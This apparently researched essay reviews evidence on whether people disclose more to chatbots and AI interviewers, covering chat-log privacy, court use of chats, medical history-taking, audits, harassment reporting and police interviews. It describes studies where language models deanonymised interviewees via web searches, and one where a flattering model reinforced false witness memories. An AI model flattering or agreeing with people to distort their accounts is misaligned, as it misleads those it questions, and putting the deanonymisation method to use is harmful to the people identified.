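Chat logs can't show whether people are more open with a chatbot than with a person. Participants in Karnam and colleagues' study averaged about 460 conversations each over roughly two years. If 35% of those contained personal data, that is about 160 per person, and hardly anyone sees a doctor that often. Someone could easily disclose more to ChatGPT in total than to a doctor and still be more guarded in any one conversation.

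People also disclose things for practical reasons. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students tended to reveal sensitive information if they thought the chatbot needed it to give a good answer. Many users of Microsoft's Copilot in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) thought it best to give as much information as possible. One realised only when asked about privacy that a search for halal restaurants could reveal something about religion. A person who describes a rash to find out what it is would probably describe it to a pharmacist too.

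Self-reports come a little closer to comparing chatbots with people. A student quoted in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) had told ChatGPT about fears that would be "hard for me to even share with a close friend". The Next Web (2026) reports that 23% of people under 30 say they have confided in a chatbot before telling a person. These reports suggest that some people find it easier to confide in a chatbot, but those who told a chatbot first may have told a friend the same thing soon afterwards.

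The records also don't show whom people thought they were telling, so they can't show whether users felt unobserved. Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that a WildChat user might have been thinking of the chat tool, the model, the company behind it, the researchers collecting the data, or some combination of these.

### The audience people don't see

Zaman and Garimella list where chatbot conversations can end up: with researchers who receive chat logs, in public datasets, with companies that retain logs under court order, and with companies that prepare them for advertising. Companies also check conversations for dangerous content. Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, reports that OpenAI has confirmed that in June 2025 it banned an account linked to the person who later carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

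*The Washington Post* analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through links and the Internet Archive had preserved, according to Slashdot. Some of the users may not have realised that their conversations could be archived and read so widely.

Companies usually remove names and other identifiers before they pass logs on. Zaman and Garimella tested how much this protects people by deleting messages in which users stated traits like their age, gender or religion, then having a language model predict some of these traits from the rest. The model predicted country well and gender fairly well, but was much worse at age. It misclassified half of the women as men and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Redaction therefore leaves some users exposed and others with a false profile, which could also be a problem if an advertiser or insurer relied on it.

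### Identifying people from an AI's interviews

Finding out someone's name is more serious than guessing one of their traits. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which its AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI at work. The script for the general workforce included the assurance that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

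In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify some of the 125 scientists in the collection. A language model first picked out the 24 interviews that seemed to mention published work. A second model then searched the web for publications matching each description. Li checked the highest-confidence matches by hand and accepted six. Each attempt cost under 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some of the matches were dissertations, which identify the scientist because they have a single author.

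The AI interviewer's follow-up questions made the interviews richer, but in several cases they were the only reason scientists gave the identifying details. Some scientists had criticised colleagues, admitted to weak technical skills or described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules.

The success rate of one in four applies only to interviews that seemed to discuss published work. The six successes are about 5% of all 125 scientists. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches that passed repeated checks, or 3.4%. Without a list of the real names, Wen and Li could not tell how many people they had missed or whether every match was right.

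They therefore built 822 artificial interviews around real people whose identities they knew. The best AI systems named the right person in 47 to 48% of them. Masking names, places and organisations helped surprisingly little. In a sample of interviews where at least one system could identify the person before masking, at least one could still do so in 85% after masking. These rates are probably too high for the average person, who has less information online than the people the researchers chose, all of whom had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work.

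Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". If so, the scientists did consent to publication, but probably few of them foresaw that a stranger could identify them from a few ordinary-sounding details about a project.

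### Are the conversations confidential?

People in the United States can't count on their conversations with chatbots staying confidential. In February 2026, a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over notes on his legal defence that he had drafted with Anthropic's Claude (Arshad, 2026, *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court*). Confidential conversations with a lawyer about the same subject would normally be privileged. One court's order doesn't settle the law everywhere, but anyone who types a legal problem into a chatbot risks the other side reading it.

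Both the police and opponents in a civil lawsuit can seek chat records, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that *The Washington Post* found 12 legal cases that had used chat histories. The true number is probably higher, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and most will never see their chats in court. The risk is concentrated among people in legal trouble, who also have the most reason to ask a chatbot about their situation.

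OpenAI has taken mixed positions on disclosing chats. It asked a US court to seal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs, citing among other things a federal law that restricts what service providers may disclose. The judge refused and allowed only narrow redactions. Lee concludes that a company can disclose chats at its sole discretion, which seems too strong given that law. But in a separate privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms stating that it may disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)), a clause few people have in mind when they ask ChatGPT about their marriage.

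### Letting people take things back

If people reveal more than they mean to, an interviewer could let them edit the transcript before anyone reads it. *Disclose with Care* tested this with 188 people whom a chatbot interviewed about using AI in job interviews, including uses they had hidden. One group could not edit their answers, a second could edit them freely, and a third could edit freely and also saw warnings next to identifying details, with suggestions such as replacing a school's name with "local school".

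People who edited without help increased the identifying details in their answers by 2.6%, because some elaborated. Those who saw the warnings removed 41% of the identifying details, and their answers remained about as relevant and clear as those of the other groups.

The most natural explanation is that people had not noticed how much they were disclosing. They may instead have clicked on suggestions just because they were offered, much as respondents in Barari and colleagues' survey accepted a chatbot's wrong categories. Everyone who could edit also agreed to let the researchers keep the original transcript, so they can't have been very worried about the researchers reading it.

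*Disclose with Care* describes its results as confirming that people overshare with chatbots, but the study had no human interviewer, so it doesn't show that people share more with a chatbot than with a human. The results suggest that an interviewer can remove many identifying details without losing the substance of what people said. It is less certain that this keeps people anonymous, given how often Wen and Li's systems identified people after masking.

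### What happens when people find out

People may confide in chatbots partly because they mistakenly believe that nobody else will read what they write. The SimSensei participants seem to have opened up partly because they felt unwatched. If the same is true of chatbot users, they should disclose less once they learn that courts, advertisers and researchers may read their conversations.

Disclosure might not fall much when people learn who can read their chats, if the sealed-envelope surveys are a guide. People also disclosed more to ChatGPT as they gained experience with it, although using a chatbot doesn't show them who can read the logs. A distant stranger is a much less frightening reader than an employer or a prosecutor, so the effect of learning about readers probably depends on who those readers are and whether they could identify the user.

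Researchers could test this by telling randomly chosen users exactly who can read their conversations and comparing what they disclose with what other users disclose. Ideally, the test would also include a human interviewer whose notes the same people can read. None of the studies described here ran such a test.

An organisation that uses a chatbot because people confide in it has a consent problem. If people would have said less had they known who would read their answers, a line in the terms of use is a poor substitute for their agreement. The organisation can tell them plainly before the first question and accept that some will say less. It can also make their answers more private by deleting the original transcripts and keeping only the answers it needs, though a single detailed answer about someone's work may still identify them.

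## What follows for medicine

Unlike participants in most of the experiments described so far, patients have something to gain by being honest, because a doctor can't treat a problem she doesn't know about. Many still keep things from their doctors.

### What patients keep back

Levy, Scherer and colleagues asked 4,510 American adults online whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things (*Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, 2018). In a sample with an average age of 36, 81% had done so, as had 61% of a second sample of people aged 50 and over.

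| Had ever avoided telling a clinician that they... | First sample | Second sample (50 and over) |
|---|---|---|
| disagreed with a recommendation | 45.7% | 31.4% |
| did not understand instructions | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| had an unhealthy diet | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| did not take a prescribed medicine as instructed | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| did not exercise | 22.2% | 21.6% |
| took a certain medicine | 15.5% | 10.4% |
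| took someone else's prescription medicine | 13.9% | 8.8% |

These figures cover a lifetime, so a person who once kept quiet about his diet counts the same as one who does so at every visit. They can't show how much patients withhold at a typical appointment. The respondents also came from online panels that don't represent the whole population. Levy and colleagues expect the true rates to be higher, since people who hide things from doctors may also hide them in a survey.

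In a newer survey, *Lying to your doctor* (O'Connor and Frias, 2025), more than half of 307 American adults admitted lying to a doctor about exercise and diet in the past year. The survey also asked them to imagine a check-up. In that case, 37% thought they would be more honest if they wrote down their concerns beforehand, which doesn't require an AI, while 24% thought they would be more honest if the doctor asked aloud, and 37% saw no difference.

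In the survey by Levy and colleagues, the most common reason people gave for withholding something was that they did not want to be judged or lectured. When the question offered this reason, people chose it in 82% of cases in the first sample and 64% in the second. A chatbot could plausibly help these patients if it doesn't lecture them. A chatbot can also spend more time with patients, which might help those who did not want to take up more of the clinician's time (45% and 36% of cases).

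A chatbot offers much less to patients who don't want something in their medical record, because what they tell a medical chatbot normally goes into that record. People gave this concern as a reason for withholding information in about a third of cases. The two most common items in the table also arise after the doctor has given advice, so an interview before the appointment would miss them. A short chat a few days after the appointment, asking whether the patient understood the advice and plans to follow it, might be more useful.

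How much a machine can help also depends on the task. Screening means asking everyone the same few questions to find people who may have a condition, while history-taking means exploring why a particular patient has come. A crisis disclosure, such as a plan for suicide, may need a response within hours.

### Computers that asked about drinking

Psychiatrists were testing computer interviews on patients by the 1970s. In *Psychiatrists and a computer as interrogators of patients with alcohol-related illnesses* (1977), two psychiatrists and a computer each interviewed the same 36 men on their first visits to an alcohol clinic. The interviews covered 72 signs of a drinking problem. The computer's findings agreed quite closely with the psychiatrists', and the estimated error rates were very similar.

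In *Can a Computer Reliably Elicit an Alcohol History?* (1989), Bernadt, Daniels and colleagues had a computer and a nurse take drinking histories from 102 patients, 48 of whom also saw a psychiatrist. The computer's histories matched the nurse's and the psychiatrist's about as well as those two matched each other. All three matched better on yes-or-no questions than on how much or how often a patient drank.

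These results are reassuring about accuracy, but they don't suggest that patients were much more candid with the computer. If they had admitted many more problems to it, its results should have matched the human interviewers' less closely. The test was also easy in some ways. Men who have come to an alcohol clinic have already partly admitted the problem, and someone who answers the same questions two or three times may try to give consistent answers.

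A study of suicide risk had a more favourable result. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) reports that in this 1973 study by Greist and colleagues, people preferred a computer assessment of suicidal thoughts to traditional methods and answered more honestly. Its summary of the study does not explain how the researchers determined that the answers were more honest, which is hard to do with suicidal thoughts.

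### Soldiers and a virtual human

Lucas and colleagues ran a test with members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. After a deployment, US service members fill in an official health questionnaire that becomes part of their military record. Many are reluctant to report symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) on it, partly because they fear losing job placements or security clearances.

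The researchers analysed answers from 24 soldiers about three core symptoms: unwanted memories or nightmares, avoidance, and being constantly on guard. Each soldier answered on the official form, on an anonymised computer version, and in a spoken interview with a virtual human.

| | Average symptoms reported (of 3) | Total "yes" answers (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Official form | 0.25 | 6 |
| Anonymised form | 0.33 | 8 |
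| Virtual human | 0.79 | 19 |

The virtual human's lead over both the official form (p = 0.01) and the anonymised one (p = 0.04) was statistically significant, but its questions were easier to say yes to. On the forms, soldiers had to say whether an experience had been so frightening, horrible or upsetting that it had caused nightmares or unwanted thoughts in the past month. The virtual human invited them to talk about "any bad dreams" about their experiences, and two coders then decided whether the answer counted.

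A second study removed this problem by using the virtual human's wording on the anonymised form too. The 126 current and former service members reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the virtual human and 1.05 on the form. This gap was much smaller and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

The gap came entirely from people with few symptoms on a separate PTSD questionnaire. They reported an average of 0.53 symptoms to the virtual human and 0.17 on the form, while people with more symptoms reported about 1.9 either way. Lucas and colleagues suggest that virtual humans could detect people whom ordinary questionnaires miss. They may be right, but an open question can also lead someone without PTSD to mention an occasional bad dream. Sorting people by a questionnaire from the same session probably also exaggerates the gap, because the low group will include people who ticked few boxes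 that day for any reason.

Everyone also completed the anonymised form before the interview, which gave them time to think about the questions. The form took yes-or-no answers, while the interview let people explain themselves. The researchers acknowledge both problems. They attribute the virtual human's advantage to rapport, but they did not test a version without rapport-building. They also did not include a human interviewer, so the studies can't show whether soldiers would have told a human less.

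The bigger difficulty for a military clinic is that the researchers promised participants that nobody would watch the interview and that the recordings would stay within the research team. A clinic has to know who people are to treat them. The studies are therefore modest evidence about what soldiers disclose in confidential research, but very weak evidence about what they would tell a virtual human that reports to the army.

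### What people say they would tell a medical chatbot

In most surveys that ask people to imagine a consultation, including Alsaad and colleagues', people say they would disclose more to a doctor than to a chatbot. In *Comparison of Disclosure/Concealment of Medical Information* (Frick, Brünker and colleagues, 2021), 148 Germans rated how fully they would discuss eight subjects with either a physician or a chatbot. The average was 2.66 out of 4 for the physician and 2.14 for the chatbot (p = 0.006). The difference was significant for illegal drugs, sexual behaviour and misuse of prescription drugs, but not for alcohol and tobacco, diet or exercise.

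The same survey found no difference in concealment, but this is probably not further evidence about honesty. The concealment scale includes statements such as "I have an important secret that I've never revealed to anyone". Agreement with that mostly reflects what sort of person is answering, so it is unlikely to change much with the interviewer.

Jorgenson, Ozkes and colleagues found a similar preference among American students in *Virtual Assistants are Unlikely to Reduce Patient Non-Disclosure*. In one survey, 144 students expected to be more truthful with a doctor than with a virtual assistant about most parts of their medical history. The exception here was sexual history, where they leaned towards the assistant, though not significantly (p = 0.12). In the German result, by contrast, the physician's advantage was clearest for sexual behaviour.

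In another student survey, most people strongly preferred either the doctor or the AI assistant. An average preference for doctors is therefore a poor reason to withhold a chatbot from patients who want one.

Bringing an AI into the consultation could also make some patients more guarded with the doctor. In *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, people were most willing to disclose information to a human doctor, less willing with a doctor who used an AI system, and least willing with an AI alone. All of these surveys measured expectations, though, and Zhang and Zhu's work on actual disclosure suggests that expectations don't reliably predict what people disclose.

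Chatbots seem most likely to help with sexual health, particularly for people from communities where the subject is taboo. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,287 ethnically diverse adults in the UK and interviewed 41 of them. Most respondents were somewhat comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information, and comfort did not differ significantly between ethnic groups. One interviewee said that someone with a typical Colombian attitude to sexually transmitted infections would rather speak to a machine. Another said they would tell a chatbot, but not a male doctor, about sexual concerns.

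Respondents did not rate the same disclosures to a nurse, so the survey can't show that the chatbot would reduce differences between ethnic groups. About 65% were already comfortable discussing sexual health with a professional. People were less comfortable giving a chatbot identifying details than health information, which is a problem for clinics because they may need a name or an address to send a test kit, give a result or arrange treatment. An anonymous chatbot could still advise people to get tested, but it couldn't check that they did.

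### Taking a history

Language models now take histories from real patients, and trials of them have so far mostly measured efficiency and quality. The largest trial described here, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 2,069 patients or their carers at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot before seeing a specialist, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. The chatbot asked about the patient's problem and sent the specialist a report.

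Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it, a reduction of 29%. The chatbot users also found communication easier, rating it 3.99 out of 5 against 3.44. The chat took about three and a half minutes, so these patients had more time in total to describe their problem, despite the shorter consultation.

The specialist's report contained only age and sex for patients who had not used the chatbot. The trial therefore compares a history taken by AI with almost no history, and a paper questionnaire might have produced part of the benefit. The trial also did not measure whether patients revealed anything they would otherwise have hidden.

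*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that chats with patients by text. A hundred patients in Boston used it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, and their clinicians then received the transcript and a summary. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Some patients said the chat lacked the intimidation or pressure they often felt in clinics.

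The study had no comparison group and did not measure disclosure, but two patients may have been more open with AMIE than with whoever booked their appointment. The researchers had excluded people whose visit concerned mental health or a known pregnancy. These two got through because the reason on their chart wasn't what they really wanted to discuss, which came out in the chat. They may equally have been saving the real reason for the doctor, and two of the 114 people who started a chat are too few to tell.

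Patients also knew that a physician was following the chat over a shared screen. This could have made them more guarded, as the hidden listener may have done in the SimSensei experiment. They mostly rated AMIE favourably, but more of them were neutral about whether it would keep information confidential and whether it was honest and trustworthy.

Other chatbots prepare patients to speak for themselves. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, found that patients felt better prepared after using a chatbot that helped them list questions for their clinician. Such a chatbot might help people who forget things or feel rushed, but patients who feel prepared may still be unwilling to mention an embarrassing symptom.

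Patients who consult a chatbot on their own may not mention it to the doctor. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey, 428 of 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit answered "No" when asked if they had told a physician. According to the paper, this should not be read as 82% concealing it, because the survey did not confirm that they went on to see a doctor. Even so, a doctor would not learn what they had told the chatbot unless they repeated it.

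### Why simulated patients can't settle the question

Many impressive results for medical AI come from simulated cases. In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, an AI system and physicians worked through such cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians. This is strong evidence of diagnostic skill, but it doesn't show what patients would disclose to either, because the simulation supplied the facts when asked.

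The same is true of tests designed for history-taking. In *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, simulated patients worked from 66 written cases, and physicians used a checklist to score how much of the relevant information each chatbot collected. This method can show whether a chatbot asks about alcohol, but not whether a real drinker would answer truthfully, because simulated patients don't risk a marriage or a driving licence by admitting that they drink.

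For a fact to reach the doctor, the interviewer must ask about it, the patient must answer truthfully, and the doctor must read the answer. Suppose a chatbot asks about drinking 95% of the time and 60% of heavy drinkers admit it. In the Boston study, clinicians had had a chance to look at the transcript or summary in 44 of the 60 cases for which they completed a survey, or 73%. If these chances are independent, the doctor learns about

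0.95 × 0.60 × 0.73 ≈ 42%

of the heavy drinkers. A chatbot that never forgot to ask would raise this only to 44%. Persuading 80% of drinkers to be honest would raise it to about 56%, and getting every doctor to read the summary would raise it to 57%. The first two numbers are invented, but the example shows why a better questioner may make little difference, and why a clinic should fix the delivery of summaries before it worries about the chatbot's personality.

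For now, the evidence supports using AI to collect routine histories that a doctor then checks with the patient, but it doesn't justify skipping the sensitive questions in the consultation just because the chatbot has already asked them.

### More symptoms, more false alarms

In screening, even honest answers can cause false alarms. Many people who sleep badly aren't depressed, and a soldier can have nightmares without having PTSD. An interviewer that gets patients to disclose more will therefore tend to flag more people with the condition, but also more people without it.

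Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a condition, and the clinic can fully assess only 100 people. The clinic replaces its form with an AI interviewer that gets people to report more symptoms, but keeps the same cut-off score.

| | Flagged, with the condition (of 100) | Flagged, without it (of 900) | Total flagged | Cases found in 100 assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 60 | 45 | 105 | 57 |
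| AI interviewer | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47 |

The AI interviewer flags 20 more people with the condition than the form does, but the clinic ends up finding 10 fewer people who have it. The clinic can't assess everyone who is flagged, and only 47% of those flagged by the AI have the condition, compared with 57% for the form. The drop of 10 assumes that the clinic chooses whom to assess at random. It would do better to see those with the most severe symptoms first, or to raise the cut-off. A cut-off that works for a form may be wrong for an interview, so the clinic should check the new scores against full diagnostic assessments before switching.

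False alarms, like false reports, matter more when the condition is rare. In the example, the AI interviewer adds about two false alarms for each extra case it finds. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had the condition and the rates stayed the same, it would add about 25 false alarms for each extra case.

Whether screening with AI interviewers is worthwhile depends on what happens to the people flagged. For a sexually transmitted infection, a false alarm may mean an unnecessary home test, which is a minor burden compared with the benefit of finding an infection. A soldier wrongly flagged for PTSD may worry about his career, and if other soldiers hear about it, they may report less next time.

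Patients also have to act on the result. Nadarzynski and colleagues asked people what they would do if a chatbot told them they were at higher risk of an infection. About 51% would visit a clinic, 17% would call one, 14% would order a home test and 4% would do nothing. If told they were at lower risk, 42% would do nothing. These are intentions, and fewer people may follow through. But they show how a dishonest answer can do harm, since someone who conceals several partners may be told they are at lower risk and stay at home.

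The evidence supports letting patients answer screening questions in private, which a form already allows. The case for replacing the form with an AI interviewer is much weaker, because the fairest comparison by Lucas and colleagues found only a small and uncertain gain. A chatbot may still be useful for patients who need a question explained or translated.

### When a patient is in danger

*Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports that a relatively high percentage of people facing potentially life-threatening situations did not tell a clinician, and that women and younger people were more likely not to. A machine that got even a few more of them to speak might save lives. Greist's early computer interview gives some reason to hope that one could, but the recent trials of medical chatbots described here provide almost no evidence either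 way.

In the Boston study, supervising physicians were ready to interrupt if a patient seemed likely to harm themselves or others, and they never had to. But the study excluded mental health complaints, so it provides little evidence of how AMIE would handle a suicidal patient. Brodeur and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots without human oversight may underestimate how urgently patients need care and handle mental health concerns unreliably.

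Someone also needs to read a crisis disclosure immediately. A summary that arrives days later, or that the doctor has no chance to open, is adequate for a sore knee but not for a suicide plan. Brodeur and colleagues describe two services with faster review. Therabot's staff monitor all of its responses and contact patients when there is an immediate safety concern. At Mo, a French health company's chatbot, a physician must rate each reply within 15 minutes.

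A hospital could let patients talk without a live observer and have software alert a clinician to signs of danger. But it would have to tell patients about the alerts, which may discourage some from disclosing what the software is meant to catch. None of the trials described here compared these arrangements.

For now, a hospital shouldn't invite patients to disclose a crisis to a chatbot unless a clinician can respond quickly. A patient who tells the chatbot he wants to die may reasonably think he has told the hospital, and may not say it again.

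## What follows for oversight: audits, misconduct reports and investigations

Oversight here means finding out what people in an organisation know or have done. A patient who admits to heavy drinking usually gets advice, but an employee who admits to padding his timesheet or reports his manager may lose his job. He may also want to protect colleagues, and he knows that a human will act on what he says.

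An AI interviewer may make an employee less afraid of being judged, but not less afraid of being fired if his manager will read the transcript. Some people also want a human to hear them. A whistleblower reports fraud so that somebody will stop it. The impression that nobody is listening seemed to relax the SimSensei participants, but it could discourage her from reporting.

People also have more to gain by lying, whether to hide what they did or to get a rival into trouble. The coin-toss games suggest that this can make them less honest with a machine than with a human.

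### Admitting to a padded timesheet

*Innovative accounting interviewing* (Pickard, Schuetzler and colleagues, 2020) provides the closest evidence from auditing. It compared an automated virtual human with human interviewers in three experiments, two of which asked employees about breaking internal controls, the rules an organisation uses to prevent errors and fraud.

*Scaling the Future of Collecting Internal Audit Interview Evidence* (Pickard and Wood, 2022), an article for auditors by two of the researchers, gives the details. The first experiment, with 290 people, measured things that should encourage disclosure, such as liking the interviewer. In some sessions the researchers blended the participant's photo into the virtual interviewer's face. Very few participants noticed, but on average they liked this interviewer better than an unaltered virtual one or a human. An auditor who did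 this secretly in a real investigation would have a hard time defending it.

In the second experiment, the researchers worked with a private university's internal audit group to interview 129 part-time employees about their timekeeping. Violations included working more hours than allowed, claiming too many hours and doing personal business at work. Of the employees who talked to the virtual interviewer, 65% admitted at least one violation, compared with 44% of those who talked to one of three humans chosen to represent new auditors.

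The third experiment used experienced human interviewers, one with 32 years of audit experience at the largest accounting firms, and also had a group that filled in a survey. This time 54% admitted a violation to the virtual interviewer, 33% in the survey and 22% to a human.

The paper's abstract says employees were "21 to 32 percent more likely" to disclose violations to the virtual interviewer, but these figures are percentage points. The relative effect is much larger, since 54% is almost two and a half times 22%.

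These estimates are imprecise. If half of the 129 employees met the virtual interviewer, the 95% confidence interval for the 21-point gap runs from about 4 to 38 points. The virtual interviewer's lead over the survey is even less certain. It would not be statistically significant if the third experiment had about 100 people in three equal groups, which would fit the reported total of more than 500 for all three experiments.

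Pickard and Wood do not mention checking the admissions against work records. But few employees would invent a violation, so the higher figures are probably closer to the truth. Even 65% seems low for a list that includes dealing with personal business at work.

The experienced interviewers got half as many admissions as the novices had. The two experiments used different people, and the virtual interviewer's figure also fell, so the difference may have little to do with experience. If experience did matter, it may be because people see a senior auditor as more able to get them fired.

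Pickard and Wood suggest that the virtual interviewer did better than the survey because people have an instinct to communicate with a face. This fits badly with evidence from Lind and colleagues and from Pickard and Roster that people disclose more to a voice without a face. The spoken questions could instead explain the difference, and including a voice-only interviewer would have tested that.

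Whether the result carries over to a real audit depends largely on what employees expect to happen to their answers. An employee may admit to a long lunch if he expects at worst a reminder of the rules, but these experiments don't show that he would admit to fraud. Pickard and Wood say the technology has had only initial tests in mock settings, and they advise organisations to run virtual and human interviews side by side for now.

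They also argue that virtual interviewers make large audits affordable. They estimate that 500 interviews of 15 minutes would take human auditors at least 125 hours and cost more than $10,500, while a survey would cost about $6,000. Neither is a large sum for a company with 10,000 employees. The better argument is that virtual interviewers can question many people at once, before those people can compare notes.

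### Reporting harassment to a chatbot

Around 80% of people sexually harassed at work do not report it, according to Flinders University research described in *'Not worth it'* (McNamara, 2026). Their reasons include fear, little faith in a good outcome and a sense that current systems won't protect them in the long term.

Spot is a chatbot meant to make workplace harassment and discrimination easier to report. According to The Conversation's *In the MeToo era, a chatbot can help people report workplace harassment*, it questions people without involving a human and gives them a time-stamped report to keep as evidence. Spot is based on the cognitive interview, a police technique in which witnesses mentally return to the scene and report everything they remember, however trivial.

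Minhas, Elphick and Shaw (2021), in *Protecting Victim and Witness Statement*, tested a research version. They showed 127 people a video, under two minutes long, in which a man hints that a colleague will be promoted if she goes on a date with him. The participants then used one of four tools to report the incident as if it had happened to them. The most advanced chatbot picked out words from their answers and asked about them, for example by inviting them to say more about "Mike".

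| Average number of details | Correct | Extra descriptive details | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open question | 14.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Questionnaire | 16.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot with fixed questions | 15.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Chatbot with tailored follow-ups | 17.9 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

The chatbot's tailored follow-ups clearly drew out more description, such as what people looked like. The chatbot produced significantly more correct details overall only when compared with the single open question (p = 0.04). It led the questionnaire by only 1.2 correct details, although Minhas and colleagues say it produced about four more than the other tools.

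The researchers also excluded people who had misunderstood the task or answered the first question with a single sentence. In a real workplace, these may be the people who most need help with a report. The paper discloses that the company that funded the study acted on behalf of Spot, and that one of the researchers co-created Spot.

The experiment tested memory. It had no human interviewer, and none of the participants had a real harasser to fear. It is decent evidence that a chatbot can help a willing person write a fuller report, but it didn't test whether more people would come forward.

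Gao's *Technology Advancements for Whistleblowing Reporting Platforms* measured people's intention to report misconduct, not whether they actually reported it. On the telephone, people were more inclined to report to a live human because they felt more supported. Online, they were more inclined to report to a virtual agent, which they thought was more efficient and gave them more control. They didn't see the online platform as significantly more anonymous than the telephone. A company that moves its hotline online may therefore benefit from using a chatbot there, but these findings don't support using one on the telephone.

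Case IQ's *AI and Whistleblowing* reports a survey in which respondents said they would be more comfortable reporting an incident to an AI chatbot or voicebot than to someone in human resources. Case IQ promotes AI tools for whistleblowing, so it has an interest in this result. Human resources staff also work for the employer, and people might be just as comfortable reporting to a human from outside the company as to an AI.

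A chatbot can help people even if they don't file a report. The one in *#MeTooMaastricht* (2019) sorts harassment into physical, verbal and non-verbal abuse and directs people to a suitable service, such as a hospital emergency department or an online support chat. It also gives information about reporting to the police and asks for consent before keeping anyone's data.

### Witnesses and false memories

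Human police interviewers often interview badly, which gives forces a practical reason to consider AI ones. In *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, Milne recalls that her 2001 national evaluation with Colin Clarke found significant deficits in police interviewing in England and Wales. In 2025, Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts proposed more use of AI in policing, including for investigative interviews.

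An honest witness can still give false evidence if the interviewer changes what she remembers. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. A control group then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading, either on a form or with one of two chatbots. One misleading question mentioned where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

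One chatbot only asked the questions. The other used a language model that the researchers had instructed to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone accepted the false detail about the car, this chatbot told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and praised their attention to detail.

| False memories (of 5) | Straight afterwards | One week later |
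|---|---|---|
| No questioning before the test | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Chatbot with fixed questions | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Language model that agreed | 1.82 | 1.84 |

Immediately afterwards, people questioned by the language model had on average 1.28 more false memories than the control group. A form with the same misleading questions accounted for 0.54 of that difference. Asking the questions in a chat added 0.26, which was not statistically significant, and the language model's agreement added 0.48. Misleading questions and false praise both did harm, and people designing an interviewer can avoid both.

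The difference also shrank with time. The language-model group had more than three times as many false memories as the control group at first, but 1.8 times as many after a week, because the control group's memories had become worse. Some people may also have repeated the false details without remembering a car, because a "police chatbot" had told them they were right.

The experiment had no human interviewer, so it doesn't show that AI interviewers distort memory more than human ones. An officer using a script with false details and praise might distort it just as much. But language models can flatter people without being told to, as the AI did in the classroom study by Wuttke and colleagues.

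A neutral AI interviewer might do better than an untrained human. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, 78 children aged six to eight watched a short video and then answered questions chosen by either ChatGPT-3.5 or an untrained university student. An assistant read the model's questions aloud, so every child heard a human voice. The model asked about 11 questions on average and the students about 23, yet the children gave the model slightly more distinct correct details (8.5 against 7.5). They also gave it fewer false details (1.7 against 2.8), but mostly because it asked fewer questions, and the number of false details per question was no lower.

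ChatGPT-3.5 and the students were both told to try to use open questions, but about 63% of the model's questions and 58% of the students' were closed, such as asking whether a man wore a hat. ChatGPT-3.5 is now very old, but *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children*, a later pair of experiments, still found that language models used fewer of the recommended open questions than humans did. Children recalled events more accurately after a language model had led the opening small talk, so a model may be more useful for putting a child at ease than for choosing the questions that follow.

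Adults seem to remember about as much when questioned through an avatar as in person. In *Look into my eyes* (Hsu, Gross and colleagues, 2023), an interviewer questioned some people about a video in person and others through an animated figure that she voiced from another room. The two groups' memory performance was statistically equivalent. In a second experiment, people gave more correct details to a figure with no face than to one with a face, but also more wrong ones. The extra details may be worth the extra errors when police need leads and can check them, but not when a conviction depends on a single witness.

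### Suspects and lie detection

Researchers have been more interested in catching suspects in lies than in encouraging them to disclose information. Pickard and Wood describe a border kiosk that the University of Arizona built with the US Department of Homeland Security. A virtual interviewer questions travellers while a thermal camera, an eye tracker and a microphone monitor them for signs of deception. A border agent then screens anyone the system flags.

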